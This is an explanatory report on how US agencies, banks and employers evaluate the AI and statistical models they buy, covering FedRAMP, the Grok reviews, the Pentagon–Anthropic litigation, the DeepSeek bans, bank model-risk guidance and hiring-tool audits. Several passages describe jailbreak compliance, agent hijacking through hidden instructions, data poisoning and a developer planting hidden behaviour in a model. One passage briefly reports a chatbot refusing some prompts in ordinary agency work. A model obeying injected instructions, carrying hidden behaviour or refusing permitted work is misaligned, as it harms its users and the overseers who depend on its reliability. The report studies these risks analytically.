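FedRAMP opened a faster route for AI chat services in August 2025. Under criteria FedRAMP (2025) published that month, a service must have tools for managing users' accounts, keep customers' data separate, be available through a GSA purchasing schedule and be able to meet the security requirements within two months. It also needs either demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the council of agencies' chief information officers. Starting with the products that most agencies want makes sense when reviewers are scarce, but it also favours developers that are already well known.

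FedRAMP reviews how a service protects data, and none of the criteria concerns the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. In a 2024 draft policy, FedRAMP stated that its process does not certify the "nature or quality" of what a service does. Its approval is therefore not evidence that a chatbot works well.

OpenAI's ChatGPT was the first service on the faster route. FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use* reported in September 2025 that the Marketplace listed it as "in process" and that agencies could still issue their own approvals. The rule that had helped GCC High spread was therefore still in place. But FedRAMP certified ChatGPT in January 2026, after about four months, which left agencies much less time to become dependent on it during the review. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that it had also met the requirements for the moderate security level.

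The AI services go through a new process called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written description of a service's security with measurable results, many of them from the company's own automated checks. These results may be better evidence than a diagram, which can go out of date. However, FedRAMP listed diagrams only as something a package for the first 20x pilot "may include". That pilot covered services at the low security level, so its requirements can't be directly compared with those for GCC High. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, companies submitted 26 complete packages, and the office had time to review 13 of them during the pilot.

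For the first three AI services, FedRAMP (2025) planned to act as the assessor itself, which it had never done. Suppliers would therefore not be paying their own assessor, but the same office would assess the services, approve them and, under its own criteria, encourage agencies to adopt them. In its announcement, FedRAMP wrote of "legitimizing the use of these heavily discounted, available services". The discounts also influence buyers, and Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compares them with the "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered the government after the cyberattacks of the early 2020s.

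FedRAMP has been doing more reviews with fewer people. It had 28 employees in September 2025, after losing more than 50 in a year, according to MeriTalk's *Waterman Teases New FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service for 2026*. In that fiscal year, it completed 144 authorisations, compared with just over 350 in the previous 13 years. At 480 hours each, 144 reviews would take about 69,000 hours, or a year's work for 35 people. Most services are simpler than GCC High, and automation should save time, but an office of this size could not examine many services that closely. Former staff told ProPublica that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp.

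FedRAMP has been slow to hire. In July 2026, Waterman wrote that the future was "pretty dark" if FedRAMP could not recruit experts from the private sector, according to MeriTalk. *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave* (Will, 2026) reports that the GSA put him on leave at the end of that month for criticising the hiring preference for veterans, and reinstated him in late August. In November, the office was still advertising for security engineers on its recruitment page, *FRCS*.

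FedRAMP now leaves more of the judgement to agencies, some of which have gaps in their own monitoring. In June 2026, the GAO recommended that the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration fully implement continuous monitoring of their cloud services (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*). A month later, Veterans Affairs clarified that a company can win a cloud contract without already having FedRAMP certification (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). This lets newer companies compete, but a department that has already signed a contract has a stake in the review's outcome, as the Justice Department did.

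FedRAMP opened the 20x process to cloud companies generally in June 2026. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that by early November the search company Perplexity had the first full certification at roughly the old moderate level. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government held certifications from the pilot, and nearly 100 products, including one from Anthropic, had begun the process. FedRAMP said that agencies already used the pilot-certified products widely but that it lacked the data to show this properly. If FedRAMP finds a serious fault in one of them, it will again have to weigh the disruption of withdrawing approval, this time without good figures on how many agencies would be affected.

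## Grok, Claude and DeepSeek in the US government

Other federal offices tested how well chatbots answer questions, which FedRAMP does not do. Officials had unfavourable findings on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, before the Pentagon agreed to use it on classified systems. The Pentagon had tested Claude, from the San Francisco company Anthropic, and used it for more than a year before excluding it. Many governments barred the chatbot from the Chinese developer DeepSeek months before the US government published its own tests of it.

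### Chatbots for a dollar or less

In April 2025, GSA, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, began negotiating government-wide prices with technology companies under a programme called OneGov. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots for $1 per agency, and Google offered its own for $0.47. In September, xAI agreed with GSA to offer Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast to any agency for $0.42 until March 2027, and to provide engineers to help set them up.

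If all 24 of the largest agencies had signed up at 42 cents each, xAI would have collected $10.08. The company presumably wanted later business, since the agreement also offered an upgrade to fuller subscriptions in line with federal security standards. When a product is this cheap, an agency has little reason to ask whether it is worth the money. But a wrong answer can do as much harm as one from an expensive chatbot, and an hour of testing would have cost far more than the licence.

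GSA's announcement does not mention testing. It includes a claim by Musk, speaking for the supplier, that xAI had the "most capable AI models in the world". Grok's public reputation was poor by then. Axios' *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business* reports that more than 30 consumer groups had asked the White House budget director, Russell Vought, to block Grok. Earlier that year, Grok had inserted comments about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations and produced antisemitic memes.

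Vought's office had issued rules for buying AI in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-22. They say that agencies should test a proposed system before awarding a contract, as far as practicable, write contracts that let them monitor its performance afterwards, and favour American products. The rules took effect for new solicitations only around October 2025, just after the Grok agreement, and an agency in a hurry can easily decide that testing is not practicable. With a government-wide price list, GSA can't test for every use because it doesn't know what each agency will use a chatbot for, yet an agency that orders from the list may assume that GSA has already done the testing.

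### What officials knew about Grok

Most public information about the government's own reviews of Grok comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), much of it from unnamed sources. According to them, the National Security Agency (NSA) carried out a classified review of several language models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with Claude and others. The findings deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

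Unnamed people also said that the Pentagon's AI office had declined to pursue any use of Grok under the Biden administration, partly because the sources of its training data were hard to trace and xAI had done too little red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses). In July 2025, under the new administration, the same office gave xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, cited an NBC News report that xAI lacked the reputation or track record that such contracts usually require.

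A GSA team that studies AI wrote a report on Grok's safety. The Wall Street Journal quotes the report's finding that Grok's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok tended to go along with harmful requests when nothing outside the model filtered its answers. Unnamed people said that the team had sent the report to top GSA officials and that safety concerns were the main reason Grok was missing from USAi, a GSA site where federal employees can try out different models. In early 2026, GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on the site. The logo appeared, but the site still offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

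Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing service, replied that the agency rigorously evaluates all such models, including xAI's, and that "we followed established procedures". That may well be true, but those procedures allowed every agency in the government to order a model that GSA was keeping out of its own trial site. NIST, the federal standards institute, has since said that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) will help GSA evaluate models for USAi at the point of purchase.

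In February 2026, xAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed to put Grok on classified systems. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, resigned that month. His team had sent memos about Grok's safety problems up the chain of command. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. Johnson did not confirm this reason and referred The Wall Street Journal to a farewell post praising his staff. A Pentagon spokesman called xAI one of "America's national champion frontier AI companies" and said the department looked forward to deploying Grok.

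The findings against Grok leave some room for doubt. The NSA reviewed a version from 2024, before xAI had released Grok 4. GSA's quoted finding is about configurations without safeguards, and an agency can add filters. Unnamed people said officials also found Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games, and a model that refuses less may be more useful for that. Yet people who had reviewed Grok for the government said more recent tests showed it was unusually vulnerable to "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data a system relies on. The Pentagon therefore had reason to test the current version, with its filters, on the work it planned to use Grok for. Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had done any such testing, which she described as typical for everything else it buys.

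Reputation cannot explain these decisions, because xAI's was bad. Price probably explains part of Grok's place on GSA's list, although its rivals were almost as cheap. Contract terms mattered at the Pentagon, since xAI agreed to let the military use Grok for any lawful purpose. Musk's standing with the administration may have helped too. He thanked President Trump by name in GSA's announcement, and the spokesman's phrase "national champion" is a political compliment. But three competitors had received contracts of the same size, so there is no public evidence that xAI got special treatment.

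The US government permitted its agencies to use Grok, but they did not use it much at first. Grok was not on USAi in February 2026, and until around then the military had relied more on Claude.

### Claude's record before the dispute

Analysts told The Wall Street Journal that the military preferred Claude because many in the industry considered it more reliable. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at a Washington think tank, said he did not believe the two were "peers in performance" across the capabilities that matter to the department. These opinions are informed, but without other evidence they would amount to little more than reputation.

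The Pentagon had better evidence, described in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special government version since March 2025. Before the Pentagon puts a new version into operation, the Pentagon and the companies that host the model test it with prompts that mimic real tasks. They compare its answers with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. An Anthropic executive gave this account, but the government did not rebut it and relied on it in its own argument. This local testing of each version is much more than Ontario did before it approved AI scribes.

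Anthropic had also passed an 18-month vetting process for a top-secret clearance. The government's lawyers could point to only one complaint about performance, which came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 the agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests the agency was unhappy with the outcome.

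### The argument over terms

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on how the military could use Claude and to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that elected leaders and commanders decide how to fight within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto.

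Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

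Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He cited Anthropic's insistence on its terms, its comments to the press, and an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

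These reasons include no test results. In the records it gave the court, the government also did not explain how Anthropic could reach a model already running on military systems, or why the Pentagon's own tests would miss a problem. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and it won one case and lost the other.

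| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
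| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Lawful, because a later chance to respond was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. When Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, the government argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin wrote that the only remaining factor specific to Anthropic was "trust", and that the distrust came from the company's criticism of the government. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

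The Washington judges applied a broader law, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes their opinion in detail. Under the 2018 act, a supply chain risk includes the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a new version, and the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also accepted the Pentagon's fear that an overly constrained model might stop working at a critical moment.

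The judges also saw no retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces that part of the opinion, which relies on the order of events. Anthropic had publicly argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract and tried to expand the relationship. In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons, and negotiations continued. The Pentagon acted against Anthropic only when it rejected the clause.

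Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.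 The designation under the 2018 act remains in force.

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April 2026, the company began giving government partners access to Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the NSA and NASA began using it. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

### What tests of Claude could settle

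Engineers can check whether Anthropic can shut down a deployed model, and the government stopped pressing the point once Anthropic had answered it. It is much harder to establish whether the next version will be trustworthy, because testers can try only a sample of prompts, and a developer could in principle train a model to behave well on ordinary prompts and badly on a rare one. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority later added that the department cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". The department has to keep accepting new versions, and each time it relies partly on the developer's good faith.

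This limits what validation can show, and gives buyers a reason to consider a developer's character as well as its test results. But it applies equally to xAI, OpenAI and Google, so the Pentagon needed evidence specific to Anthropic to single it out on this ground. Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations shows that it will hold out for its terms even when a large contract is at stake, which is a sensible reason for the military to prefer another supplier. That conduct is weak evidence of planned sabotage, since a company planning it would be unlikely to announce its objections and offer to help move the customer to a competitor, as Amodei did. The appeals court did not need to find such a plan, because on its reading an openly restricted model was enough of a risk.

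Neither judge's reasoning stops the Pentagon from choosing a less capable chatbot with fewer conditions on its use. Lin wrote that the department is free to select the supplier it wants. If it considers unrestricted use essential, a restricted chatbot's good test scores do not make up for the restrictions. But the department still has to find out whether the replacement works, and the reviews of Grok gave it reasons to check.

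### Why governments barred DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 when it released R1, a model that seemed to come close to the best American ones at a much lower cost. Within weeks, several governments had restricted its chatbot. Italy's data protection authority blocked it after DeepSeek gave answers about its handling of personal data that the authority considered inadequate. Taiwan barred government agencies from using it because information might leak to China. Australia ordered its removal from government devices, citing the amount of data it collected and the possibility that a foreign government could demand that data. Several US states and federal agencies also banned it from official devices.

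These governments acted on what data DeepSeek collected and which government could demand it, not on tests of how well the model answered questions. South Korea came closest to citing a test. Its privacy regulator examined the app's data traffic, which was the right thing to test, and found that the app was sending users' data to the Chinese company ByteDance. The regulator suspended new downloads in February 2025 and lifted the suspension in April, after DeepSeek had made changes. A company has no comparable way to get a ban lifted when the ban is based on country of origin.

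The American measurements came later, in September 2025, when CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best, and one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. The largest differences were in security. When attackers hid malicious instructions in the material an AI agent was working on, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models. When a common technique was used to get around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times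 as often as American models did.

These figures deserve some caution. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, so it is not neutral when it compares American products with a Chinese competitor's. It counted low adoption among DeepSeek's shortcomings, although the number of users doesn't measure quality. The 94% figure describes the model without any filters a customer might add, and the cost result depends on which American model is used for comparison. Still, DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how they behave, so other researchers can download them and repeat the tests, which is a better check on bias than an assurance from CAISI would be. The choice of benchmark also can't easily explain security differences this large.

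When CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, it put the model's capabilities about eight months behind those of the leading American models. By that measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly as capable as the best American models of August 2025, when GSA agreed to offer Claude and ChatGPT across the government. An eight-month gap is therefore a poor reason to bar a model from office work that agencies were willing to give to similarly capable models.

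### When origin is a good enough reason

The bans can be sound even if DeepSeek's models are good. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. If a civil servant pastes a confidential draft into the DeepSeek app, which stores it on a server in China, the Chinese authorities could demand the text even if the app summarises it perfectly. The risk comes from the law and from where the data are stored, and a government can establish both without testing the model.

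Strictly speaking, this is not exclusion by reputation, because a company with a spotless record would be subject to the same law. European governments can make a similar argument about American suppliers, because US authorities can order those suppliers to hand over data stored abroad.

The argument is also narrower than some of the bans based on it, because it applies only to the app and other services that send data to DeepSeek. An agency that downloads the weights and runs the model on its own isolated computers sends nothing to China. Other risks remain, such as political slant in the answers, weak resistance to hijacking, and perhaps hidden behaviour that nobody has found. CAISI has shown that the first two can be measured. An agency has much more reason to worry about slant if it wants to summarise Chinese news than if it wants help with spreadsheet formulas.

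Hidden behaviour is the hardest case because testing cannot rule it out, just as it could not for future versions of Claude. A government may reasonably count a developer's country of origin against it if there are specific grounds to think that a hostile state could make the developer tamper with a model. China's intelligence law provides stronger grounds for that concern than Anthropic's contract terms do. How much the concern should count depends on the use. Even a small chance of tampering may be too much for a weapons system, but it probably matters very little for drafting a press release on an isolated computer.

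## Banks and employers that must check the models they buy

The Pentagon largely decided for itself how much testing a chatbot needed. US banks had less freedom for about 15 years because their regulators expected them to validate the models they used, including the ones they bought. New York City has had a narrower rule since July 2023 for employers that use software to screen job applicants. Under both rules, firms are expected to look for evidence beyond the supplier's claims, but the rules differ in what counts as evidence and who decides whether a firm has to produce it.

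### What regulators asked of banks in 2011

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to spot fraud and to estimate how much they could lose. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing these models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted nearly the same text in 2017.

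The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines validation as checking that a model performs as expected for its purpose. The bank reviews the model's design and the data behind it, monitors the model in use, and compares its predictions with what later happened. The people who do this should not have built the model, and should not use it or have a stake in the result. They also need enough standing in the bank to get a bad model changed. The guidance states that all of this "applies equally" to models that a bank buys.

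Under the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a bank should learn what it can from a model's developers, but it should not treat their word as impartial or as its only evidence of the model's quality. The guidance makes no exception for developers with a good reputation.

Many suppliers keep their formulas secret, and the guidance explains how a bank should check their models anyway. Before buying, the bank should require the supplier to explain the product's design and intended use, provide test results, and state where the model may not work. It should find out what data the supplier used to build the model and whether they resemble the data on its own customers. If the bank can't see the code, it should rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. In sensitivity analysis, staff change an input slightly, such as a borrower's income, and see whether the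 output changes by a reasonable amount. In benchmarking, they compare the model's answers with those of a different model. The bank should then keep checking the model against the bank's own results and have a plan in case the supplier withdraws the product or goes out of business.

A buyer can check a model's results without seeing its formula. Suppose a supplier claims that 2% of borrowers with a certain score will default within a year, and a bank makes 5,000 loans to such people. The bank should expect about 100 defaults. If defaults are independent of each other, the number would fall between about 80 and 120 in 95% of years, and a count of 200 would show that the model is badly wrong for this bank's customers. Defaults tend to cluster in recessions, so the real range is wider. The test's weakness is that the bank must wait to see who defaults, and for long loans the guidance recommends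 watching early warning signs as well.

A bank that found significant deficiencies in a model was supposed to stop using it or restrict it tightly until someone fixed them. It was also supposed to review each model at least once a year and validate any material change before putting it into use. When a bank replaced a model, it was supposed to run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare both sets of results with the actual outcomes. The four-site test of Epic's second sepsis model used the same design.

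### Whether banks did it

Examiners' findings about individual banks are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many banks validated their models or how well they did it. The public record consists mostly of failures large enough to attract an investigation.

The best-known failure came within a year of the guidance, when JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model in January 2012 to measure the risk of a trading portfolio in London. The portfolio went on to lose more than $6 billion. The bank had built the model itself, so the case is not evidence about suppliers, but it shows how validation can go wrong. The bank's task force reported in 2013 that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the model's estimate of volatility. An internal review group knew about the spreadsheets but signed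 off on the model after too little testing against past results.

The cost of compliance is just as hard to establish, and neither the 2011 guidance nor its successor estimates it. The 2011 text acknowledges that outside validators cost money and need time to learn a bank's data and systems. Comparing a model's predictions with results should be one of the cheaper parts of compliance, since lenders already record defaults. Reviewing the design of a secret model is likely to cost more and give the bank less information.

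A bank also has its own reasons to test. If a credit model is wrong, the bank loses money on the loans and can see the losses in its accounts. Banks would therefore do some validation without any rule, and the public evidence does not show how much the guidance added.

### Can a small bank validate a model?

Small banks object that they have no statisticians. The 2011 guidance partly addressed this by allowing banks with fewer or simpler models to do less. Under a footnote, a less complex bank that relied on suppliers' models might not need technical developers on its staff. It still had to choose models suited to its size and business. In 2017, the FDIC generally exempted banks with under $1 billion in assets from the guidance, unless they used models heavily or in risky ways. In 2025, the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate models every year.

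A shortage of data is harder to get around than a shortage of staff. A bank that makes only 200 such loans at the same 2% default rate would expect four defaults, and anything from one to eight would be unremarkable. If the true rate were 4%, twice what the supplier claimed, the count would still fall within that range about 60% of the time. Hiring a statistician would not help the bank learn much from one year of its own defaults, but the bank could combine several years of loans, pool results with similar banks or compare the model with a credit bureau's score.

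So the objection is sound for the smallest banks, at least on outcome testing. It is much weaker for a bank with $20 billion in assets, which has plenty of loans to test on and can afford staff to do the testing. Since April 2026, the guidance has largely not applied to a bank of that size either.

### The 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The table lists the changes that matter most to a bank buying a model. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, identified several of them.

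| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All sizes, with less expected of banks that use models less | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Supplier's test results | Supplier should provide them | Bank should understand the model's design, data and performance |
| Plan for losing the supplier | Expected | Not mentioned |
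| Generative AI | Did not yet exist in its present form | Excluded |
| Banks that don't comply | Left unclear, though the text referred to "supervisory expectations" | No criticism from examiners for that alone |

Under the new text, validating suppliers' products is still "an important element" of managing model risk, and banks should still compare a bought model's output with real outcomes. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. But a bank that skips validation and has not yet had such problems no longer has to fear criticism for departing from the guidance.

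The head of the American Bankers Association welcomed the updates as "necessary, practical and actionable" and pointed out that the old guidance predated major technological developments, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). Sullivan & Cromwell also note that the old definition of a model could cover a wide range of quantitative tools, and it makes little sense to validate a simple spreadsheet as if it were a credit model.

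The exclusion of generative AI is harder to defend. The regulators explained it by calling generative models, and agents that act on their own, "novel and rapidly evolving". Yet the 2011 guidance already had a sensible approach to novelty, which was to require extra caution. If a bank could not properly validate a new model in advance, it was to record what it had been unable to check, tell senior management, and add other controls until it knew more.

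Sullivan & Cromwell point out that banks using generative AI still have to manage its risks under their general duties. The OCC announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), where it also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. On November 4, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative AI and agents. The OCC calls the technology "Super Intelligence", the term used in a recent executive order. The framework has sections on testing and suppliers, and it sensibly ties the strength of controls to what could go wrong. A simple agent that can start payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

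But the framework is advice to examiners. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. As of December 2026, then, no federal guidance of this kind advises banks to test a chatbot they buy on their own cases before using it.

Examiners can still ask banks about their use of AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report that regulators had begun to raise AI in routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The effect of such questions depends on what happens when a bank answers poorly. The top Democrat on the Senate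 Banking Committee has urged federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### Screening tools inside personnel software

Employers often get screening tools from the company that already keeps their records, as hospitals did with Epic's sepsis model. Workday sells software for managing staff, pay and recruitment, and more than 11,500 organisations use it. Applicants apply and recruiters review applications through Workday, and an employer can switch on AI features in the same system.

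Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes three of those features, which are at issue in a lawsuit. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with the job posting. Spotlight measures how well an application fits the employer's requirements. Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new vacancy. Workday says two companies built the three features on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them.

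Employers can have Workday's software without using its AI. According to Workday's filings, 112 of the employers named in applicants' statements had enabled at least one of the AI features and nearly 500 had not, which means less than a fifth used any. These employers are not a random sample of Workday's 11,500 customers, but the figures are a reason not to count every customer as endorsing the AI.

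Why the 112 did so is unknown. They may have trusted Workday's name, liked having the feature one click away, or tested it and found that it worked. The public accounts of the lawsuit do not report what any of them knew about the tools beforehand.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its software, and that the algorithm had discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Rejected applicants normally sue the employer, but Workday had not employed him or rejected him in its own name.

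Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him amend it. In July 2024 she rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, since it does not find workers for employers, but allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Federal discrimination law covers agents, and a company becomes an employer's agent when the employer hands it part of its hiring. Mobley had alleged that Workday's software recommended some applicants and rejected others. If that was true, employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday.

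That ruling unsettled suppliers, who tend to describe their products as tools the customer controls. The court decided only that Mobley's allegations, if proved, could make Workday liable.

In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide group of applicants for the age claim so that lawyers could notify people and invite them to join, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026, she refused to dismiss further claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). These included claims under California law, which she let proceed because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

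On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that, for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on whether the software caused any rejections, and did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged do not include it. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

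These descriptions come from one side, and one of the arguments is weak. Workday says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers that had enabled the features and from those that had not. But successful applicants had no reason to join the lawsuit, so those who did join would report failure everywhere, whether or not the software made it more likely. A useful comparison would include everyone who applied and show whether older applicants did worse relative to younger ones when an employer had a feature turned on.

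No court has found that Workday's tools disadvantage anyone. It is also unproved that the software scored most of these applicants, that its scores led to their rejections, or that Workday acted as the employers' agent. After more than three years of litigation, the two sides still disagree about whom the software scored. An ordinary applicant who gets a rejection email cannot find out alone whether the software scored them.

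### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to make employers check hiring tools before using them. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

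The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for a job, and the software passes 400 men and 240 women. The men's selection rate is 40% and the women's is 30%. The impact ratio for women is their rate divided by the highest group's rate, 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

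Federal guidelines from 1978 include a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose audit shows 0.75, or even 0.40, complies with it by publishing the number, though that number may help plaintiffs who sue under other laws.

The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks good employees. Software that chose applicants at random would score close to 1.0 for every large group. The audit does not cover age or disability either, so a perfect result for a Workday feature would not address the age claim in Mobley's case.

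Auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. The tool passes 40% of the men at every employer, and 40% of the women at nine employers but only 20% at the tenth. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.95 in the pooled data but 0.50 at the tenth employer. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data, though the average may still hide its own ratio. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other employers' results.

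### How an employer can decide that it is exempt

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules define those words narrowly. An employer is covered if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to override a conclusion reached in another way.

A company that bases its decisions 40% on the software's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on references needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 30% for the score and 40% for the interview, it doesn't, although the same software is still scoring the same people. Few companies use explicit weights, so in most cases the employer judges for itself how much its recruiters rely on the score, and it doesn't have to file that judgment with the city or explain it to anyone. An employer can most easily avoid the audit by concluding that its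 recruiters make the decisions, which is also Workday's main defence.

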